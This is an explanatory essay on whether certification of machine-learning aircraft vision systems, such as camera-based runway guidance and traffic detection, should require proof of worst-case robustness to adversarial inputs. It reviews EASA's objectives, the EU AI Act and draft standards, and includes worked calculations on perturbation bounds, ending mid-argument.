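# Should aircraft vision systems have to withstand worst-case adversarial inputs to be certified?

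## Aircraft vision systems, adversarial examples and what certification asks

Aircraft vision systems use onboard cameras and image-processing software to determine things a pilot would otherwise judge by eye, such as where the runway is or whether another aircraft is close. Recent designs rely on machine learning. Engineers train a neural network on many labelled images, adjusting its numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a very small, carefully chosen change to an image can make such a network fail. Aviation authorities therefore have to decide whether a manufacturer must show protection against such changes before the equipment flies. This decision still mostly concerns future products. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft then carried no AI components, even in entertainment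 systems.

### Two functions, from camera to user

The first function is landing guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, works through an example in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), a preparatory text that comes before formal rules. The Swiss company Daedalean developed the system, which serves small aircraft landing on hard-surface runways in daylight and clear weather. A forward-looking camera is its only external sensor. In outline it works like this:

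1. The camera captures an image, and conventional software prepares it for the network.
2. A neural network finds the runway in the image. Conventional software tracks the runway from frame to frame and cuts out the part of the picture that contains it.
3. A neural network works out the runway's geometry from that smaller picture.
4. Conventional software uses the geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway (its "pose") and smooths the result over time.
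5. A cockpit display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is to the side of, above or below the chosen glide path, much as a radio-based instrument landing system does.

Only steps 2 and 3 use machine learning, but all later steps depend on them. If the network misplaces a runway corner, the pose and guidance will be wrong. Designs differ in how much they leave to the network. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a system in which only the runway detector is learned, with conventional algorithms for tracking and pose. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adds a check, adapted from satellite navigation integrity monitoring, that rejects faulty network outputs during flight. Designs also differ in where the output goes. In EASA's example, the pilot reads a display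 and flies the aircraft, whereas some of the research systems surveyed in *LARD 2.0* (2026) pass the result straight to guidance and control software, so far in simulation.

The second function is visual detection of other aircraft. Existing collision-avoidance equipment relies on the other aircraft carrying compatible equipment, whereas a camera can detect aircraft that have none. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, describes a system meant to supplement the existing equipment. Conventional software splits a 12-megapixel image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. For each tile, a neural network outputs a box around every airborne object it detects, a category (fixed-wing aircraft, rotorcraft, drone) and a confidence value. A conventional tracker then links boxes from successive frames into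 tracks, which bridges some missed detections, and holds back new tracks until further detections confirm them, which removes some false alarms. The system outputs a list of tracks, perhaps once a second, with relative position, size and time to collision.

That list can go to a pilot, who uses it to look for the traffic, or to a flight computer that acts without a pilot. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) models the automated case, in which the controller estimates the intruder's relative position and velocity and commands a climb or descent. According to *AVOIDDS* (2023), a public dataset and simulator for this task, older computer-vision methods could not pick out aircraft below the horizon against cluttered ground. Designers therefore accept the difficulties of learned detectors.

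### How certification normally works

Certification starts from what happens when a function fails. Safety engineers list the failure conditions, such as "the display shows a plausible but wrong glide path", and rank each by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. Conditions with worse effects must be rarer. The US FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on one accepted way of complying, sets out the scale for large aeroplanes. The last column below gives the development assurance level that the industry standard ARP4754 normally assigns to each class.

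| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, crew may not cope, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
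| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A |

A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition. The numbers are guidelines, and the FAA treats meeting them as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. They are meant for large aeroplanes. The FAA sorts small aeroplanes into four certification classes, and the numbers do not apply to all four.

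Probabilities of this kind suit parts that wear out or break at a measurable rate, whereas software fails because it contains mistakes. Engineers can find those mistakes directly in a simple system by testing every state. For a complex system, the FAA accepts in its circular that exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, and lets the applicant (the company seeking approval) rely on development assurance instead. This is evidence that the system was developed in a disciplined way. Engineers write requirements, check that they are complete and correct, trace each one into the design and verify the result against it. The assurance level, from A down to E, sets how rigorous the evidence must be.

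The applicant must also show that equipment works in the conditions the aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet, such as turbulence, lightning, precipitation and strong radio fields. The FAA relies on certification standards and precedent to limit how severe the conditions in that demonstration must be.

Learned components fit this scheme badly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, from three aerospace manufacturers, explain why in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Training images, rather than a written requirement, convey what a runway looks like. Engineers can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it implements, but they can't do the same for a network's parameters, which have no individual meaning. The usual measure of test thoroughness also fails. In ordinary software, engineers check which parts of the code their tests have exercised, because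 an untested part may hide an error. But every neuron in a network helps process every image, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

Schopferer, Donkels, Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center note in *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation* that established risk analysis relies heavily on statistical failure rates, and that how to assess those rates for avionics built with machine learning is an open question.

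EASA's response is "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to the training data, the training process and the trained model. The applicant declares an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the learned component is meant to work. For landing guidance, these would include distance to the runway, glide slope, weather, time of day, and image properties such as brightness and contrast. Because experience is limited, EASA will at first accept no learned components that contain items at levels A or B. This restriction matters for landing guidance because EASA considers that the system can contribute to failure conditions up to Hazardous even when it only feeds a display, and on a large aeroplane a Hazardous condition would ordinarily require level B. EASA expects more severe failure conditions if the system is connected to an autopilot.

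### Adversarial examples and worst-case robustness

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. Security specialists call using one against a working system an evasion attack. The attacker changes only the model's inputs, whereas in a poisoning attack the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. An attacker may prepare an evasion attack by feeding a model many inputs and studying its outputs, which EASA's glossary lists as an "oracle" attack.

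The property that would rule out successful evasion needs a precise statement. Let f be the model, x a camera image and y the correct output for that image, for example the true positions of the runway's corners. Let S(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the model has to withstand, and let τ be the largest error that the application can tolerate. The model has worst-case robustness at x if

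**for every x′ in S(x): error(f(x′), y) ≤ τ**

The perturbation bound is the stated limit on the alteration, and it determines which images S(x) contains. A common choice in research allows each pixel value to change by no more than a small amount ε, so S(x) contains every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all pixel values i. Other choices allow any pattern inside a patch of limited size, or a limited shift in brightness. People disagree about which of these, if any, corresponds to something that could happen near an airport. In every case, S(x) should contain only images for which y is still correct and can still be recovered. This rules out a sheet over the lens, for example, because no model could find the runway from the resulting image.

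The formula covers a single image, so a requirement would also have to specify whether the formula must hold for every image that the ODD permits or for a sample of them. EASA's glossary defines a model's "stability" with a nearly identical formula, but it compares the two outputs with each other and not with the correct answer, so a model that gave the same wrong answer for every image would be perfectly stable.

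Average performance is a different quantity. Engineers set aside N test images, run the model on each and calculate

**average error = (1/N) × Σ error(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)**

where i now counts images. If the test images resemble those of ordinary flights, this figure estimates how well the model does when nobody is choosing its inputs with bad intent. The worst-case condition concerns whether a bad image exists inside the bound, however rarely it would turn up by chance. Since the unaltered image x normally belongs to S(x), a model that is robust at an image is also accurate there. The reverse does not follow, and a model can score almost perfectly on the test set while a damaging alteration lies close to every image in it.

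A simple calculation shows why an attack can shift a model's output far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights all have size w but can be positive or negative. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains n = 786,432 values. If random noise moves each value up or down by ε, the effects mostly cancel, and the output typically shifts by about εw√n. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move every value by ε in the harmful direction, so the effects add up and the output shifts by εwn. That is √n, or about 890, times as much, although no value has changed by more than it did under the noise. Many real networks behave roughly like weighted sums when the changes to their inputs are small, and the calculation that guides their training also gives an attacker the harmful direction.

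More ordinary testing does not close the gap. If each of the n pixel values in an image can stay the same or move one step up or down, the image has 3ⁿ variants, a number with about 375,000 digits. Random sampling will almost certainly miss the few variants that an attacker would search for directly.

### Altering the pixels or altering the scene

An attacker can make the alteration in two places. A digital attack changes the pixel values after the camera captures the image and before the model processes it. The attacker can control each value separately, as in the calculation above, but needs access to the aircraft's electronics or data. Someone with that access might have simpler options, such as replacing the guidance output itself.

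A physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera, so it needs no electronic access. The attacker might paint a pattern beside the runway, lay out printed panels, project light onto the ground, or put markings on a drone so that a detector misses it. But the attacker cannot control individual pixels, and the pattern has to keep working while its apparent size and angle change as the aircraft approaches and while weather, shadow and camera noise interfere. A pattern that keeps working stays in view from frame to frame, and a tracker that smooths out isolated errors may then help less because the errors are all in the same direction.

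The distinction between digital and physical attacks also affects how to define the bound. A limit on how much each pixel value can change suits a digital attack. For a physical attack, it makes more sense to limit an object's size, position, brightness and appearance at different distances, because a small object with strong contrast can change a few pixels a great deal. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack on vision models, but how far their results transfer to an aircraft in flight is contested.

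### The question

The question is whether an applicant for approval of a learned vision function should have to show that, throughout the function's operational design domain (ODD), no change to the input within a stated perturbation bound can push the error beyond a stated tolerance. The regulator could apply the tolerance to the network's own output or to the guidance and alerts produced after tracking and monitoring. The second option is closer to what matters for safety, but it requires analysing more of the aircraft.

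Regulators could make worst-case robustness a safety requirement on the model, which the applicant would have to demonstrate alongside accuracy and performance in poor conditions. They could instead address adversarial inputs in the security risk assessment, the existing aviation process in which engineers identify deliberate threats to a system, rate their effect and likelihood, and decide which protections it needs. A third option is to leave visual attacks out of equipment certification and rely on airport security, law enforcement and crew procedures to deal with people who tamper with what an aircraft's cameras see.

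## What EASA's robustness and security objectives require

EASA discusses adversarial inputs in most detail in Issue 02 of its concept paper, the 2024 text that contains the landing guidance example. The paper consists mainly of numbered objectives, each stating what an applicant should do or show. Under most of them, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", its current idea of how an applicant could meet the objective. EASA calls the paper a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and expects to complete the means of compliance as research, certification projects and industry standards progress.

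Eight EASA objectives are relevant to this question. The LM objectives cover the training process and the trained model on the developer's computers. The IMP objectives cover the inference model, the version converted to run on the aircraft's hardware. The IS objectives cover information security.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Inputs EASA has in mind | Hostile or "adversarial" inputs named? |
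|---|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set metrics and acceptable levels for stability and robustness | For stability, perturbations representative of the ODD | No |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability across the ODD | Expected fluctuations, such as sensor noise | No |
| IMP-09 | Verify the inference model's stability | The same | No |
| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Edge cases such as snow and fog, out-of-distribution inputs, "adversarial" test cases | Yes |
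| IMP-10 | Verify the inference model's robustness in adverse conditions | Edge cases such as snow and fog, out-of-distribution inputs | No |
| IS-01 | Identify security risks that affect safety | Evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks | Yes |
| IS-02 | Document how to mitigate those risks | Threats found under IS-01 | Through IS-01 |
| IS-03 | Verify that the protections work | For evasion, the adversarial cases of LM-13 | Yes |

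### Stability under ordinary fluctuations

Under LM-02, which comes first in the process, the applicant documents the metrics it will use for the model's stability and robustness and the levels it will accept. EASA leaves both choices to the applicant because acceptable levels generally depend on the use case. Its one constraint is that the level of perturbation for stability should be representative of the ODD. For example, if the ODD includes dusk and a camera produces more noise at dusk than at noon, the stability tests need to include the dusk level of noise. EASA gives no matching instruction for robustness, so the applicant decides how large an alteration to consider.

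LM-12 requires the applicant to verify the trained model's stability across the whole ODD, and IMP-09 requires the same for the inference model. Both objectives concern stability under the fluctuations EASA anticipates in operation, and EASA gives sensor noise as its example. The tests should include nominal, edge and corner cases.

If a camera's noise moves each pixel value by up to two steps on a scale of 256, an engineer could add noise of that size to test images from across the ODD and measure how far the detected runway corners move. A worst-case requirement could use the same two-step bound. But the noise test only samples alterations within that bound at random, and the weighted-sum calculation above shows how much larger the effect of a chosen alteration can be than that of random noise of the same size. A model could therefore pass LM-12 and fail a worst-case requirement with the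 same bound.

Covering the "whole ODD" does not require the engineer to test any particular pixel patterns within a given combination of conditions. Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that verification is complete, which includes stability tests covering the ODD and performance tests covering all pairs of ODD parameters. An ODD with ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, has about 9.8 million combinations of ranges but only 1,125 pairs of ranges, so covering the pairs is workable. This spreads the tests over distance, glide slope, light and weather.

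### Robustness and the "adversarial" test cases

LM-13 is the only learning assurance objective among the eight for which EASA mentions adversarial cases. The anticipated means of compliance lists these tests:

- singular points and edge or corner cases inside the ODD, such as snow or fog for a camera;
- out-of-distribution cases, meaning inputs unlike the data for which the applicant designed the model;
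- "adversarial" test cases.

EASA puts "adversarial" in quotation marks and defines adversarial cases loosely, as those "not based on the requirements" that may still affect the expected behaviour. Under this definition, an engineer who tests an image of a truck parked across the runway threshold is running an adversarial test if no requirement covers trucks. The test involves no attacker, and the image need not be close to an ordinary one.

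A few lines later, EASA uses a narrower meaning when it suggests that applicants use optimisation tools to "mimic an adversary searching for an input attacking the ML model". Its example is mixed-integer linear programming, which finds the best solution under constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The engineer gives the solver the network's parameters, one image and a limit on how far each pixel value may move. The solver then searches for the permitted change that does the most damage to the network's output. If it runs to completion, it either returns a damaging image or shows that none exists within that limit for that starting image.

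EASA is mainly interested in the damaging images, which the applicant would add to the collected data before retraining the model to make it more robust. EASA calls formal methods a promising means of compliance with LM-13, but observes that in current research they appear limited to local evaluations. A local result holds only in the neighbourhood of one image, so it does not extend to the next frame of the approach or to every runway and lighting condition in the ODD.

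Retraining on an attack image also means that the image can no longer be used as a test, because elsewhere in Issue 02 EASA wants the test data to share no data points with the training data. The applicant would have to attack the retrained model again and would probably find new failures. EASA does not say how many rounds of attack and retraining are enough, or how hard the applicant must search in each.

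IMP-10 repeats LM-13 for the inference model, including the edge cases and out-of-distribution cases, but omits the adversarial cases. This could matter because the inference model is the one used in flight. During conversion, engineers may change the arithmetic, for example to a fixed-point format that rounds numbers differently, and an attack that fails on the trained model might then succeed on the converted one. IMP-06 could fill the gap. Under that objective, the applicant shows that conversion has not damaged a set of defined model properties, which could include resistance to adversarial inputs. EASA does not prescribe which properties to include.

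The omission has a larger effect when the applicant buys a model. EASA distinguishes commercial models that the applicant converts itself from those supplied already converted, such as a software library that the supplier has verified on a target platform. Already converted models are subject to IMP-10 but not LM-13. Read literally, this means an applicant could install one without meeting any learning assurance objective that mentions adversarial cases, even though an attacker may be able to buy the same model and practise on it. The security objectives would still apply, but for evasion they lead back to LM-13.

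### The security objectives

Under IS-01, the applicant should identify information security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning. EASA lists evasion among the aspects that the applicant "could address", which is weaker wording than the "should" used in the objectives.

For mitigation, covered by IS-02, EASA refers the applicant to a catalogue of protections specific to machine learning, published in 2021 by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. EASA notes that some of these protections appear to be in line with its own learning assurance objectives. Under IS-03, the applicant verifies that the chosen protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. EASA gives an example technique for poisoning and refers to the adversarial cases in LM-13 for evasion.

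The two groups of objectives therefore depend on each other. The security assessment identifies the attacker and determines how much risk is acceptable, following the existing process in the guidance document AMC 20-42, and tests on the model supply the evidence. Neither group specifies how far the attacker can alter the image. LM-13 does not start from an attack scenario, so the test engineer cannot derive a limit from it. IS-01 starts from threats, but EASA does not ask the applicant to define the set of alterations an evasion attacker is assumed to be able to make.

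EASA acknowledges that no commonly recognised protection measure has proved effective in all cases, and that a learned component's initial protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore says that systems containing learned components should be resilient and should fail "safely and securely" if a new kind of attack succeeds. This differs from worst-case robustness because an aircraft could meet this aim even if its runway detector were easy to fool, provided that something else caught the bad output in time.

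EASA also treats the two groups differently when an applicant falls short. It expects that some applicants will not fully meet the learning assurance objectives, because they cannot examine a neural network closely enough. It lets them compensate with "safety risk mitigation", such as a monitor that watches the output and switches to a conventional backup. It does not accept such mitigation for gaps in meeting the information security objectives. So a monitor could make up for weak results under LM-13, but not for an incomplete security assessment. The applicant could still propose the same monitor as a security protection under IS-02, but would then have to verify under IS-03 that it works against the attacks in question.

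### No bound and no proof over all inputs

None of these eight objectives contains a number for how far an input may be altered, and none asks for proof that the model behaves acceptably for every input in a set. The closest thing to a mathematical guarantee is in LM-04, under which the applicant provides "generalisation bounds". These limit the difference between the error that engineers measure during development, E_in, and the error to expect in operation, E_out. In the form that EASA gives, with γ for the tolerated gap and δ for the accepted chance of being wrong, such a bound reads:

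**P(|E_out − E_in| < γ) > 1 − δ**

The probability reflects the randomness in how the training data are sampled. Both errors are averages over images, and EASA cautions applicants to take this into account when they use the errors in the safety assessment.

These bounds are also hard to obtain for large networks. EASA cites a classical one in which the gap stays below

**√((d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)**

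where N is the number of training images and d measures how varied the functions are that the type of model can represent. If d and N are both one million, the formula gives about 0.83. That is useless for an error rate, which cannot exceed 1 anyway. Bringing the figure down to 0.05 would take about 3.5 billion images. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data, and points applicants to bounds obtained from a large test set instead. Even a very tight bound would still describe average error and leave the worst case open.

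An applicant could still write a worst-case requirement by defining its robustness metric under LM-02 as the largest error within a stated perturbation bound. It could also derive one from its security assessment. Objective DA-02 includes information security requirements in the minimum set that the applicant should capture for a learned component, and under DA-10 the applicant verifies each captured requirement. If the security assessment concluded that the detector must withstand a printed panel of a certain size beside the runway, the applicant could make that a requirement on the model. Issue 02 allows such requirements, but an applicant could also meet its wording with a modest set of adversarial tests.

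### How the demands scale

EASA adjusts the objectives according to the development assurance level and the "AI level", which grades how much authority the system has. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work in a team with a person who can override them, and Level 3 covers advanced automation. Issue 02 addresses only Levels 1 and 2.

For each objective and assurance level, EASA specifies whether the applicant should satisfy the objective with independence, should satisfy it without independence, or may decide whether to satisfy it. In aviation practice, independence means that someone other than the developer does the checking. Objectives IS-01 to IS-03 have a second scale, based on the security assurance levels used in product certification. At the lowest grade of that scale, the applicant and the authority negotiate whether the applicant must meet the objective.

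Both scales vary how binding an objective is and how independently it must be checked. Neither specifies the size of the perturbation, so a more critical component does not have to withstand a larger or more precisely defined attack.

EASA handles the most serious cases by initially excluding items at assurance levels A and B. It cites limited experience and the lack, so far, of means of compliance for some of the challenging objectives that apply at the highest levels. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for one item by pairing it with an independent one. EASA does not allow this for items inside a learned component, so a manufacturer could not lower a runway detector from level B to level C by adding a conventional cross-check.

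The exclusion limits what a successful attack could do but does not make the attack harder. EASA intends to revisit the limit as experience with machine learning grows, and would then need a means of compliance with LM-13 adequate for functions whose failure could kill people. Service experience alone will not be enough to provide one, because years of uneventful landings show little about how a detector responds to a pattern that nobody has yet put beside a runway.

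### Conditions for a real project

A concept paper is not binding until EASA applies it to a project. EASA can do so through a special condition, a requirement it adds when existing certification specifications do not adequately cover a novel feature. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (SC-AI-01, 19 April 2022) is a final special condition under the specifications for small aeroplanes. EASA wrote it after receiving a proposal during recent certification projects to embed a neural network in a system.

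The special condition requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective in the main guidelines chapter of the concept paper's Issue 01, published in December 2021, and to plan the development accordingly. EASA added no perturbation bound, attack scenario or robustness figure. It listed "pertinent guarantees on robustness" among the challenges that machine learning raises, but said a special condition was needed because the existing specifications did not adequately cover explainability and ethics-based assessment.

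SC-AI-01 shows that EASA is willing to make its objectives compulsory for an applicant before formal rules exist. It does not show that a learned traffic detector has been certified, because a special condition sets the terms for an approval without granting one, and EASA did not name the applicant, the product or its function. The 2024 statement by Luettig and colleagues is about commercial aircraft, so it does not settle the question for small private ones.

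### The move towards formal rules

EASA's formal rulemaking on AI is numbered RMT.0742. In Issue 02, EASA planned to start with a "Part-AI", a set of rules for all aviation domains with accompanying guidance, and then work out what else needed changing in each domain. The first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, took a somewhat different form. According to the Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), EASA published it on 10 November 2025 as "detailed specifications" with associated means of compliance and guidance. Detailed specifications are technical standards that EASA issues itself. They are less binding than an EU regulation and easier to revise.

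EASA presents the proposal as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and as a framework that could later extend to other aviation domains. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article from an aviation training publisher, lists technical robustness, explainability and safety risk mitigation among the proposal's elements. It also reports that EASA would classify systems by their level of authority and also use safety impact to adjust the assurance requirements. Issue 02 uses the same two criteria.

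EASA has reconsidered at least some of the concept paper's objectives one at a time. In slides inviting comments on the proposal, it marked some of the ethics objectives as unchanged and moved the material on overreliance to human factors. On robustness, EASA's public summary of the proposal does not address whether LM-13's successor keeps the adversarial cases from Issue 02, whether those cases now extend to the inference model, or whether the verification of defences against evasion still relies on them.

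Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the consultation would run for three months. It has closed, and EASA's responses were still pending in September 2026. A second proposal would link the general framework to existing aviation regulations and so bring it into ordinary aircraft certification. In the terms of reference for the task, EASA states that it intends to amend all related certification specifications and lists about a dozen sets of rules, including the 2023 regulation on information security in aviation organisations.

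EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, the last under its current AI roadmap, for a ten-week consultation that ended on 12 August 2026. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA did not mention any change to the treatment of adversarial cases or evasion in its announcement. The extension to Level 3 still matters because there may be no pilot to look out of the window and notice that the guidance display is wrong.

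### The AI Act and the draft standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its robustness paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A separate cybersecurity paragraph explicitly mentions adversarial examples and calls for measures against them "where appropriate". EASA made a similar division but also placed adversarial cases among its robustness tests.

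The Act does not set a perturbation bound either, and it leaves the measurement of robustness largely to later work. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the difficulties of putting the provisions into practice in light of machine learning research. The analysis is for those developing harmonised standards, European Commission guidelines, and the benchmarks and measurement methods foreseen in Article 15(2).

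The AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 amended the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components. These rules cover airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. A manufacturer of a runway detector therefore has no direct duty under Article 15. Its duties depend on how aviation rules implement that article, and "taking into account" leaves EASA considerable freedom. EASA could satisfy Article 108 by requiring manufacturers to assess and mitigate evasion attacks, without demanding worst-case robustness.

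CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *prEN 18282* covers cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems over their life cycle. Its scope repeats the Act's list of attacks almost word for word, including adversarial examples and model evasion, and keeps the qualification "where appropriate". It also ties the technical solutions to "the relevant circumstances and the risks", so the protection depends on the threat, as in a risk assessment. The standard would affect aircraft only if aviation rules or EASA's means of compliance drew on it.

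SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that publish many of the documents applicants follow, are jointly developing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In Issue 02, EASA described the standard as still under way and expected to use it to complete the means of compliance, so it matters more in practice than its voluntary status suggests. If it defines how to carry out an adversarial test, EASA may adopt the definition, which would give LM-13 some of the detail it now lacks.

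The FAA has published less specific material than EASA. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and planned work but has no comparable list of objectives for applicants. In it, the FAA distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use, favours an incremental approach, and looks to industry consensus standards. US researchers have also tried another method on a learned runway alignment system. The method replaces prescribed development steps with a few "overarching properties" that the finished product must have, one of which is correct behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions. Whether a vision system would have to handle a pattern that someone has deliberately placed beside the runway would then depend largely on whether that pattern counts as foreseeable.

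## The case for making worst-case robustness a safety requirement

The safety argument for requiring worst-case robustness rests on the idea that an adversarial example is a defect in the trained model, whether or not an attacker ever uses it. On this view, the applicant should have to show that no such defect exists within a stated bound, for much the same reason that it has to look for errors in ordinary software.

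No one appears to have argued for the full claim in print, but several groups hold parts of it. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues come closest in their white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). They wrote it for DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme, in a working group with members from Airbus, Thales and Safran. They left cybersecurity out of scope, including attacks on training data, but covered evasion attacks, which they treated as a matter of robustness. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey built around aeronautical standards, also focuses on adversarial robustness and explainability.

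The idea that a safety property should hold for every input in a set comes from formal-methods researchers. Kouvaros et al. applied a verification tool called Venus to a neural controller trained to assist landings at airports without a control tower. Venus either identifies conditions under which the controller is locally robust or produces counterexamples. EASA, Daedalean and NASA authors make other parts of the argument, although some of them draw milder conclusions.

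### Behaviour that nobody specified

Engineers check conventional avionics software against its requirements and also look for code that no requirement explains, because they want confidence that the software does nothing unintended. EASA listed the lack of any guarantee against "unintended function" among the main challenges of machine learning. Brat repeats that concern in the NASA presentation *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* and goes through EASA's first draft guidance to see where NASA's research tools could help.

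Cima and colleagues describe an example from Daedalean's own work, in which a network trained to detect aircraft reported a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. The network had apparently learned something close to a rule that triangular objects are helicopters, which no engineer had asked for. An adversarial example is similar evidence that the output depends on some pattern of pixel values that no requirement mentions, though engineers usually have to guess what the pattern means.

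Such errors are also repeatable. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input. An image that causes an error once will therefore cause it every time, much like an input that triggers a software bug. An engineer who found an input that corrupted a display would ordinarily treat this as an error to fix, even if the input was unlikely to occur.

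Taken literally, this argument would exclude every learned detector, because all of them make some mistakes on unseen images and each mistake would count as an unintended function. A regulator could also reply that a misplaced runway corner breaks the existing requirement to locate the corners, so it belongs in the error rate that the applicant already reports. Delseny and colleagues do not go that far. They want the demonstration to be proportionate to the risk. For critical functions, they want applicants to quantify or bound the effect of poor robustness on the system's reliability, which an applicant could do while still knowing of inputs on which the system fails.

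### A claim about every input

EASA wants stability across the whole operational design domain (ODD), and its definition of stability covers every pair of sufficiently similar inputs. Tests only sample those inputs. If an engineer runs N random tests and sees no failure, they can usually conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Three million tests without a failure therefore support a rate below about one in a million. However many random tests the engineer runs, they can't show that the rate is zero, which a claim about every input requires.

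Delseny and colleagues consider average accuracy over a dataset insufficient to decide whether a system is safe. They also argue that failing to find an adversarial example by attacking a system proves nothing about its local robustness. Nor does adding a defence, since by their account other researchers had broken each published defence within a few weeks. For critical systems, they reject the common research practice of measuring robustness by counting how many adversarial examples an attack finds.

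The samples may also be unrepresentative. Brat names runway identification as a task for which engineers can't assume that images in service will be statistically identical to the training and test images. Engineers who made that assumption would be overconfident about performance. For path identification, a related task, the NASA team built test sets at increasing distances from the training data to see where performance dropped.

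Cima and colleagues agree that a good average can hide poor performance in one region of the operating space. They propose examining average errors separately over subsets of the space, but those averages still don't measure the worst case within each subset.

They are less worried about isolated failures. They describe a point where the model's output jumps, so changing one pixel might restore an adequate answer. The next camera frame will differ slightly, so the error is unlikely to last long enough to get past the tracker. This reasoning treats the network like a sensor, whose individual readings are always somewhat noisy, and is the main alternative to treating it as software. Engineers accept occasional bad readings from a sensor if they know how often these occur and whether they come in runs, but they expect to correct a reproducible software error. Much of the disagreement about worst-case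 robustness is over whether a learned detector is more like a sensor or more like software.

### What a search for the worst input can find

A deliberate search can find failures that random testing would almost never reach. Delseny and colleagues describe a method that adjusts an image until several networks trained for the same task give different outputs, which exposes corner cases in at least one of them. Brat suggests using Prophecy, a NASA tool that infers candidate rules of the form "if the input lies in this region, the output has this property" and then tries to prove them. Brat would also use it to generate adversarial inputs for robustness analysis. With either method, engineers learn about a weakness before the equipment enters service, which is useful even if no attacker would ever have found it.

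EASA already invites searches of this kind in its guidance, so their usefulness does not by itself justify a new requirement. A requirement would add a pass mark, because the applicant would have to keep working until no failing input remained within the bound. A different kind of search may also suit safety work better. Brat describes AdaStress, a tool that runs simulations to find the most likely path to a failure. Its results are therefore weighted towards failures the aircraft might meet, whereas an adversarial search looks for the smallest alteration that causes a failure, however improbable.

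Training classifiers to resist attacks can also make them less accurate in bad weather. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared ordinary image classifiers with ones trained on attack images or on noisy images. Both kinds of training improved overall performance on a broad set of image corruptions but made the classifiers worse in fog and at low contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, an ordinary classifier was 85.7% accurate and one trained on attack images was 55.3% accurate. The classifiers sorted everyday photographs, so the size of the loss may not carry over to runways, but landing systems do have to cope with fog and low contrast. A worst-case requirement would therefore have to be added to requirements for ordinary bad weather rather than replace them.

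### Random noise and aimed alterations

A calculation shows how much protection an ordinary safety target gives against the worst input. Take an image with n pixel values, and suppose that the network's answer becomes wrong on the far side of a flat boundary at distance d. Distance here means the length of the alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Now add random noise to every value independently, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation s. The error rate is therefore

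**error rate = Φ(−d/s)**

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. For an error rate of one in a billion, d has to be about 6s.

The noise as a whole is much longer than that, with a typical length of s√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, this is about 388s. An alteration of length 6s is about 1.5% as long, but it is enough to cause an error if someone aims it straight at the boundary. The table gives the result for other error rates.

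| Error rate under random noise | Distance to the boundary | Aimed alteration, as a share of typical noise length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1s | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.3s | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.2s | 1.3% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0s | 1.5% |

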